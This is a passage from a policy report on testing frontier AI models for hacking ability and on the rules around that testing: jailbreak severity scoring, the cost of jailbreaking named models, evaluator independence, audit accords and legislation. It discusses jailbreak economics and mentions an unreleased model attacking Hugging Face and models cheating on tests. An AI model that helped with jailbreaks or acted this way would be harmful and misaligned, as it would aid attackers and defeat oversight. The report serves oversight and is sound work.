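- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and tasks it works on. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
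- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks.

The raters add up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters can raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. In one of Anthropic's examples, which SecurityBrief UK summarises, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

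Adding the scores can rank jailbreaks in a surprising order. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, and raters score two invented jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret technique that helps experts build a new kind of exploit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Public prompt that gives beginners slightly better help with many tasks | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

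The public prompt is probably a bigger threat to hospitals, and the secret technique to a defence ministry. If someone posts the secret technique online, its total score rises from 6 to 10 even though the model hasn't changed, so a published score should include a date.

The first axis also fits the hospital example badly. Fable 5's filters are meant to block help with gaining higher privileges and moving through a network, the skills the gang lacks. But the draft's test is whether a jailbreak is useful to experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that turned the gang into competent intruders might not score very high. Help to novices is one of the two thresholds that members of the Frontier Model Forum typically use, and the severity scale should probably give it more weight.

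Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks against current tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix them, but it works less well for deciding whether to release a model, because the baseline keeps rising.

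The June jailbreak shows why it matters who assigns the rating. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, the jailbreak added almost no capability and might have rated CJS-0, even though it led to export controls. Officials might have accepted that score from Anthropic, or dismissed it because the company's own product was at stake. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, and a co-author complain that developers contest the severity of outsiders' findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

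No later version of the scale seems to have appeared by early December, and no other developer seems to have published a score. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, which should give it real cases to rate. Before anyone adopts the scale, the drafters could give the same twenty jailbreaks to raters at five organisations and publish how often they agree. If developers consistently rate jailbreaks of their own models lower than other raters do, they should not be the ones rating them.

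The scale's ratings also need to be tied to required actions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS, the common scoring system for software flaws. Many organisations use CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first. A hospital group could similarly use its contract to require the developer to fix any jailbreak rated CJS-3 within seven days.

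The number of reported jailbreaks is a poor way for buyers to compare developers, because a developer that invites researchers to look for jailbreaks will have more reports. FAR.AI avoids this problem by testing every model under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and in Grok's weakest area the cost was $24. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of request, that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

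The hospital gang could afford $300 but probably not $14,000. However, criminals can reuse or sell a universal jailbreak, and if 50 gangs shared the $14,000 cost, each would pay $280. A safeguard standard based on cost should therefore also account for how many people could use the same technique before the developer blocks it.

### How industry bodies reach agreement

The Frontier Model Forum mostly writes up its members' existing practices in technical reports, such as the one on cyber thresholds from February, and offers them to official bodies. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose models to a planned testing standard, and pointed to four of the Forum's reports. According to Meserole, the Forum has also put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations, and its members have agreed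 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Six companies can agree faster than an open standards committee, but a report on shared practice can hardly demand more than the least willing member accepts. The Forum's report on outside assessment, for example, recommends it only "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Competition law is another limit. Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust rules allow them to share. A joint decision to hold back models above a certain score would presumably need even more care, since competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they sell.

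MLCommons, an industry body that builds shared benchmarks, aims for broad consensus among developers and other users of its tests. Its working group on AI risk released an early version (0.5) of a jailbreak benchmark, with a paper explaining the method. The main result, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, is a "Resilience Gap", which measures how much less safely a system behaves under well-known jailbreaks than under ordinary conditions.

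The Resilience Gap is a poor threshold by itself. A system that falls from 98% safe answers to 83% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5, even though the second system is much less safe. The benchmark also measures safety in general, so it can't replace a test of hacking. MLCommons's Resilience Gap reflects how often known jailbreaks work, while Anthropic's CJS scale rates how much harm a particular jailbreak could do.

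No industry scheme covers all the large American developers. The last column of this table shows who signed a September accord with the White House that includes outside audits.

| Company | Forum member | Named as drafting the severity scale | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
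| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | No | No | Yes |

xAI makes Grok, the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's ranking, and it has stayed out of the Forum. This is a standard weakness of voluntary schemes, because the companies that would have to change most have the least reason to join. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. Google takes part in all three schemes, and FAR.AI still broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300.

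### Who runs the test, and who pays

A developer that runs a shared test on its own model can choose favourable settings, even if someone else wrote the test. An outside tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and often needs the developer's funding too.

Irregular is a commercial laboratory that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. It wrote the FrontierCyber benchmark, runs it, and sells testing to companies whose models it scores. Little public information is available about its fees. There is no evidence that it has softened a result, but a firm in this position knows that it could lose its next contract by reporting a poor one. FAR.AI has a similar problem, since it ranks developers' safeguards and also tests models before release for many of those developers.

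METR's constraints are easier to see because METR discloses them. OpenAI's communications and legal team had the right to approve one post, and OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation. METR's findings still embarrassed OpenAI, so the company did not use these powers to produce a flattering report, but readers can't tell what they would have learned without the constraints.

In September, after the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. They ask for these terms:

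- **Independence.** No frontier company owns or governs the evaluator or has other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings.
- **Access.** Evaluators see the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can speak to staff alone.
- **Publication.** Evaluators control their own text. The company can redact it only for a limited time, and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
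- **Protection.** The company can't punish an evaluator for an unwelcome result, and the evaluator's funding continues after one.
- **Several evaluators.** Each company hires more than one organisation and lets them publish their disagreements.

A communications team's right to approve a METR post is hard to reconcile with the publication condition. The letter also recommends AEF-1, a set of standard terms for outside evaluations, and lists a METR risk report from May 2026 as an early use of it. An evaluator may therefore work under stricter terms on one project than on the next, and each report should state which terms applied.

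Several signatories run testing organisations that would gain work if every developer had to admit evaluators. But the terms would also cost some of them money, because a firm that assesses a developer could no longer sell that developer much else. The condition about several evaluators has already proved useful. When Irregular and UK AISI seemed to disagree about whether Astra could attack hardened targets, it became clear how loosely everyone was using the word "hardened".

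The protection condition is the hardest to meet while each developer picks and pays its own evaluator. One solution is a common fund. Eight developers paying $5 million each per year would give it $40 million, four times CAISI's budget. An independent board could assign evaluators to models at random, so no developer could choose a lenient one or drop a strict one. The fund would work only if companies committed for several years, since otherwise they could punish all the evaluators by leaving.

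### Separating the rule-maker from the assessor

Public bodies can also have conflicts of interest. Because the NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold for covered models, the Federation of American Scientists proposed in October that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres to do the testing instead. The government pays for these centres but doesn't run them directly. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

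The proposed assessors' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers and gain nothing whether a model passes or fails. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, based on the functions those organisations perform.

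The federation compares its plan to FedRAMP, the programme through which cloud companies get permission to sell to federal agencies. In FedRAMP's traditional process, the government sets the security requirements, an accredited private firm tests the cloud service against them, and an agency reads the report and decides whether to authorise the service. The cloud company pays the firm, and a separate accreditation body checks that the firm is competent and impartial.

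| Scheme | Who sets the rules | Who tests | Who pays the tester | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, traditional process | Government | Accredited private firm | Cloud company | Federal agency |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies led by the NSA | Government | Government | NSA's director |
| Federation's proposal | Agencies led by the NSA | Federally funded research centre | Government | Cleared federal agencies |
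| September accord | Each company | Outside auditor or evaluator | Presumably the company | The company, overseen by its board |

The proposal protects the assessor well from pressure by developers but less well from pressure by the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which funds these centres, and the federation counts their existing ties to the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage. If the NSA wanted to keep a model restricted for its own use, an assessor that relies on the same department for funding might hesitate to disagree. A research centre with another sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would be more independent. The NSA should also have to answer in writing whenever it overrules the assessor.

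Adding an assessor also takes time. If the assessor needs 10 of the 30 days the order allows, the agencies have 20 left for everything else. That seems acceptable for a decision that could restrict a major product, especially if the assessor prepares its tests before the model arrives.

Accreditation would be harder for hacking tests than for cloud security. Two competent assessors will usually agree on whether a cloud company encrypts its backups, but they may get very different scores from the same AI model, because the score depends on how well each assessor draws out the model's abilities. An accreditation body that checked only paperwork would miss this difference in skill. Accreditation bodies also need an agreed procedure to check laboratories against, and none yet exists for hacking tests.

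The accreditation body could test each applicant's competence by providing a model and a cyber range on which careful earlier testing had found a success rate of 20%. In 50 independent attempts, a competent laboratory would see between 5 and 15 successes about 95% of the time. A laboratory that reported 2 probably has poor tools or instructions, and one that reported 30 may have missed cheating by the model. The body could also hide a leaked answer in the range and check which laboratories notice it. Laboratories would repeat the exercise every few months with a newer model, since skill at testing last year's agents may not carry over to new ones.

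### The deadline for hiring auditors

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed an agreement that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The signed text is also titled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. It has four parts: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.

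The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish, nor any statement of whether they will publish anything.

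The commitments have no legal force of their own. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. A company that missed the deadline would not break a law, but it would break a promise to the president, which could hurt it after the events of June. A company that falsely claimed to have been independently audited could be in more trouble, because it might have misled customers or investors.

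The published terms don't name a standard for the auditors to apply. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor will "monitor model safety". The accord describes a narrower task. According to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, the auditor will in effect apply the company's own standard.

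Suppose a company's rule is to test each model on the hospital network with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and to restrict any model that scores above 7%. A new model scores 4%, so the company releases it, but it would have scored 15% with 50 million tokens per attempt. The auditor could truthfully report that the control operated as intended, and a customer might take that to mean the model was safe.

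The deadlines create another problem because the companies must hire their auditors a month before their internal standards are due, and some will be tempted to ask the auditor to help write them. Desai writes that the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls "deserves scrutiny", and notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. These omissions matter, even though Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

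Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The December timetable does not change that. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and sees a path toward a standard for self-regulation. That path is plausible if the six companies ask their auditors for comparable work, but no standard will emerge if each company negotiates its own scope in private.

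The companies could prevent this in the contracts they sign in December. Each contract could require the auditor to do the following:

- Run at least one hacking test itself, with tools and a token budget that it chooses.
- Judge whether the company's thresholds and tests fit its threat model, as well as whether staff followed them.
- Follow a published method, such as NIST's statistical guidance, and report the settings that other testers would need to repeat the work.
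- Take no part in designing the controls, and disclose any other business with the company.
- Report directly to the board committee, and publish its scope, main findings and exclusions within 60 days of finishing.

A company that can't find one auditor able to do all this by December 31 could hire an accounting firm to check its records and controls, and a specialist laboratory to test its models.

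## Adoption through law and formal standards bodies

The six companies that signed the September accord can choose what their auditors check, because the accord names no standard. Legislators can take that choice away, but they rarely write a test themselves. A law usually states a duty in general terms and refers to a standard or code for the details. A company that follows that standard or code counts as having met the duty. A company may use another method, but must prove that it is good enough.

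A law might require developers to test whether a model could take over a hospital's network. The standard would specify the simulated network of 40 machines, the token budget, the number of attempts and the 7% threshold. Engineers could later update the simulated network without another vote in parliament, but legislators may never read the numbers that determine the test's outcome. The legal duty is also hard to enforce until the standard is written, which is roughly the situation in Europe now.

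### The EU's duties and the code behind them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

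The Act gives developers several ways to show that they comply. A harmonised European standard would offer the best protection, because regulators presume that a developer that follows one has met the duties it covers. Until such a standard exists, a developer can rely on an approved code of practice, which helps show compliance but creates no such presumption. A developer that uses neither must convince the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

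The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55, but it has to justify its methods without relying on the Code.

Cyber offence is one of four risks that the safety chapter requires every signatory to assess. The definition covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and includes models that make such attacks much easier for newcomers or much more damaging. A signatory has to do the following:

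- **Set levels in advance.** The developer describes how its model could contribute to an attack and defines measurable levels of ability, with a safety margin. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached.
- **Test the model.** The evaluations must be at least state of the art and reproducible, and the results must hold outside the laboratory.
- **Bring out its full ability.** The testers' tools and effort have to match what realistic attackers could manage.
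- **Admit outside evaluators.** Independent experts test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
- **Report to the AI Office.** The developer sends its results and its reasons for accepting the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.
- **Report incidents.** A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model calls for a first report within five days.

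These are good rules about method, and they cover most of the settings on the reporting checklist. But the code doesn't specify a test, token budget or threshold. One developer could set its hospital threshold at 7% and allow 50 million tokens per attempt, while another could choose 40% and 2.5 million. Both could claim to follow the code, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the second developer's reasons were good enough.

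The AI Office will therefore probably set the real standard case by case, in reports that the public mostly won't see. Signatories must publish summaries only where these help assess or reduce the risks. The office could improve on this without new legislation by publishing each year the range of budgets and thresholds it has accepted for cyber offence, without naming the companies. Evaluators elsewhere could then copy the better choices.

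The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers have been in force for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly the office will interpret the code.

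### How the formal bodies make a standard

ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, which send experts and cast votes. A standard from their joint AI subcommittee passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and several must promise experts | Up to 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group writes the draft | Several months to more than a year |
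| Committee | The subcommittee's members comment until they broadly agree | 8 weeks or more per round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks, after time for translation |
| Approval | National bodies take a final yes-or-no vote, which they can skip if the enquiry went well | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the text | About 6 weeks |

At ISO's enquiry stage, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. The four ballots and comment rounds alone take 40 weeks. ISO plans for a project to take 18 to 36 months after approval, and a difficult one can take longer. A committee that needs to publish sooner can issue a Technical Specification, which skips the enquiry but has less authority.

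ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, is often faster. Companies, universities and governments join it directly, and its technical committees can approve a Technical Specification themselves. A full European Standard must also pass a combined enquiry and vote by national bodies, which takes about 90 days. The British government published a code on securing AI systems in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a Technical Specification by April and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI could move this fast because the government had already written the text and consulted on it. A cyber evaluation standard could take the same route if UK AISI or NIST supplied a mature draft.

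In the EU, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has requested it, checked the finished text and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the other two European bodies, for standards on high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. They missed the April 2025 deadline. The request did not cover general-purpose models, and no harmonised standard for testing such models seems to exist yet.

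Several formal standards do touch on AI testing, but from other directions:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI work |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published 2025 | Overview of testing AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Project under way by 2025 | Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Project under way by 2025 | Security threats to AI systems |
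| ETSI TR 104 066 | Published 2024 | Security testing of AI |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Basic security requirements for AI models and systems |

None of these documents sets a test or threshold for a model's hacking ability. The security documents cover how to protect AI systems, so a developer could meet every requirement in EN 304 223 and still release a model that can take over hospital networks. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a process for managing risk, regardless of what its models can do.

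The most useful existing text may be ISO/IEC 18045, which laboratories use to certify ordinary products such as smart cards. It rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment it takes. Drafters could use the same scale to describe a cyber range. "Hardened" would then mean that a human attacker would need, say, a month and expert skills, and laboratories that disagreed about a range would at least be comparing the same quantities.

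### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which partly fills the gap that Executive Order 14409 leaves. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

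The law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, though it doesn't prescribe a test. If NIST or ISO published a standard for hacking tests, those developers would have to explain publicly what they had done with it. This pressure is light, but it would apply as soon as the standard came out, without any change to the law.

SB 53 also shows how a legal definition can narrow a test. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The three criminals in the hospital example direct the model themselves, and extorting $5 million from each of ten hospitals would bring them only $50 million. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without testing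 for their attack.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but its duties don't begin until January 1, 2027. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. One good test report could probably satisfy all three states, and much of it could go to the EU too.

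### The bills in Congress

Congress has produced many AI bills but has not yet passed a law on testing frontier models. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the stronger proposals came after that.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million a day and the same catastrophe thresholds as California's, 50 people or $1 billion. The July version, summarised in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department under secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. *Dem lawmaker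 hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without the formal support of her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. In early December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

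Two other bills would do less. Obernolte's bill would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST.

Suppose a new model takes over the simulated hospital network in 12% of attempts, well above the 7% mark:

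| Bill | Who writes the standard | Who tests | What could happen to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mostly the developer, within federal rules for its framework | Licensed private verifiers | The government could block it as dangerous, but no binding federal safety standard defines a fail |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, with CAISI setting many of the rules | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block it for failing a federal standard |
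| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verifiers | The developer could not release it without approval |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | CAISI | CAISI | Nothing automatic, since the bill mainly gives the centre a legal basis and a budget |
| Warner's bill | The AI Risk Board | NSA, which gets the model before release | The NSA would know about the result but would get no new power to stop the release |

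SAFE gives the government the most direct control over the quality of tests. Its evaluators would see a model before the company used it internally, so they could catch an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain ability. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model without the tests meant to justify doing so. The bill would be safer if it required CAISI to publish interim thresholds within, say, 90 days.

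MONITOR has the simplest consequence, which is that a developer can't release its model without approval. Hashim and colleagues suggest that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Public approval criteria would at least improve on the June shutdown of Fable 5. But the scheme would depend heavily on the private verifiers being independent. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

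Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, twice its current budget. He called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The bill would prevent a later Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre, but it would not require developers to hand over their models.

Warner's bill would require a developer to give the NSA its model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. The executive order only invites developers to do this. A developer that failed to comply would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, or pay at least $100,000 a day. For a model that earns $20 million a day, the minimum fine is half a percent of revenue, so a court would have to impose far more to deter a large company. The board would decide which abilities make a model risky enough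 for the rule to apply, but the list of its duties sets no deadline. Until the board decided, developers would have to guess whether the 21-day requirement applied to them.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Politico published the confidential text in October, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the terms. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A 12% score on a simulated hospital network would be very unlikely to prove such a risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

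In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tougher legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give testers time to run a cyber range several times, which they often can't do in the weeks before a launch. Amodei opposes a general pause.

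In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require companies to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Cruz said the talks were about biological or nuclear threats, so the bill might not cover hacking. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is not part of those talks, published a separate framework in October. It would have NIST set the standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

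This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then, so a drafter should treat the current texts as starting points.

### Why make the rules binding

Jacobs made the general case for legislation in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." A law would apply even to companies that stay out of voluntary schemes, such as xAI, which has not joined the Frontier Model Forum. It would also protect careful developers, who now risk losing customers to rivals that skip the expensive tests.

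*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies publish a shared scale of hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Cyberattacks would be one of the hazards, and each level would have its own required safeguards. The paper argues that without such levels, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them and courts struggle to decide who is liable.

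Binding rules can also limit the government. A statute could require officials to publish criteria, meet deadlines and allow appeals, and a developer could sue if they didn't. After the June shutdown, Anthropic might well prefer a strict law to informal pressure.

### Weak tests and powerful companies

The best argument against binding rules is that they could make a bad test permanent. ExploitBench, for example, went from hard to solved in about four months, so a law that named it would have been out of date before most of SAFE's duties could begin. A legal presumption makes this worse, because a developer that passes an obsolete test can use the pass as a defence and has little reason to pay for a better test on which it might do badly.

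Rules can also favour large companies because compliance costs them a smaller share of revenue. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.025% at one that earns $20 billion. Revenue limits such as California's exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, even if their models are dangerous. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to standards meetings for three years, which gives them more influence on the text. Warner's board would include experts from AI developers, but they would have to stay out of decisions that directly benefited their employers.

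Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". OpenAI's support for independent audits, reported by CBS News in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, raises the same suspicion. A company can support a rule because it is good, because it hurts competitors, or both, so its motives are a poor guide to the rule's quality. Better questions are whether a new developer could afford the test and whether the incumbents could fail it. The leaked Anthropic bill would make failure very unlikely, because almost no test result would be enough to block a model.

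A legislature can avoid most of these problems by keeping the test itself out of the law. The statute could specify the duty to test, the threat models it covers, the publication of results and the consequence of crossing a threshold. A public body would choose the tests and budgets and could replace them quickly, and each approved test would lose its legal effect after 12 months unless that body renewed it. Passing should count as evidence of compliance unless the developer knew of a stronger result from its own testing. To keep costs down for small developers, the government could run the range and charge them only for computing time.

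## Agreement between countries

A government can regulate only the developers within its jurisdiction, but criminals can use models developed anywhere. The gang in the hospital example could live in one country, attack hospitals in a second and download its model from a third. A testing standard that applies only in the hospitals' country would do little to protect them.

Developers face the opposite problem, because several governments may want to test the same model. If ten countries each take two weeks with it, one after another, the release is delayed by 20 weeks. Separate tests also label more models by mistake. In the earlier example, the NSA had a 34% chance of labelling a model that was below the threshold, because one success in ten attempts was enough. If five countries apply that rule separately, the chance that at least one of them labels the model is 87%. Pooling their 50 attempts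 would give a much better estimate of the model's true success rate, but only if all five laboratories run the test in the same way.

### The network of government institutes

Government testers try to agree on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has no power over developers. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed the name around the time of a meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

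Its members have run three joint exercises:

| Date | Subject | What the members did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot of joint testing | Tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect |
| February 2025 | Testing in different languages | Compared ways of evaluating models across languages |
| July 2025 | Agents | Tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

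The Moonshot platform is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes focused more on differences in testing methods than on the model's scores. It recorded how each test was run so that members could discuss how those differences affected the results.

The third exercise is the most relevant to hacking. The EU AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI lists participants from every member except the United States. These exercises are useful practice, but a developer can't yet expect a result from one member's laboratory to be accepted by the other nine.

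In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers who compare models to score them all in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings to bring out each model's best performance. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the guide and get different hacking scores because one had better tools. A cyber standard could avoid this by also requiring a run with shared settings.

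The guide leaves out tests of agents. After the members met in Seoul in July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that their next guidance would focus particularly on these tests.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* used ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 browser flaws, and The Last Ones, the British 32-step range. The assessment compared Kimi K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more precise ExploitBench scores from the charts.

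| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
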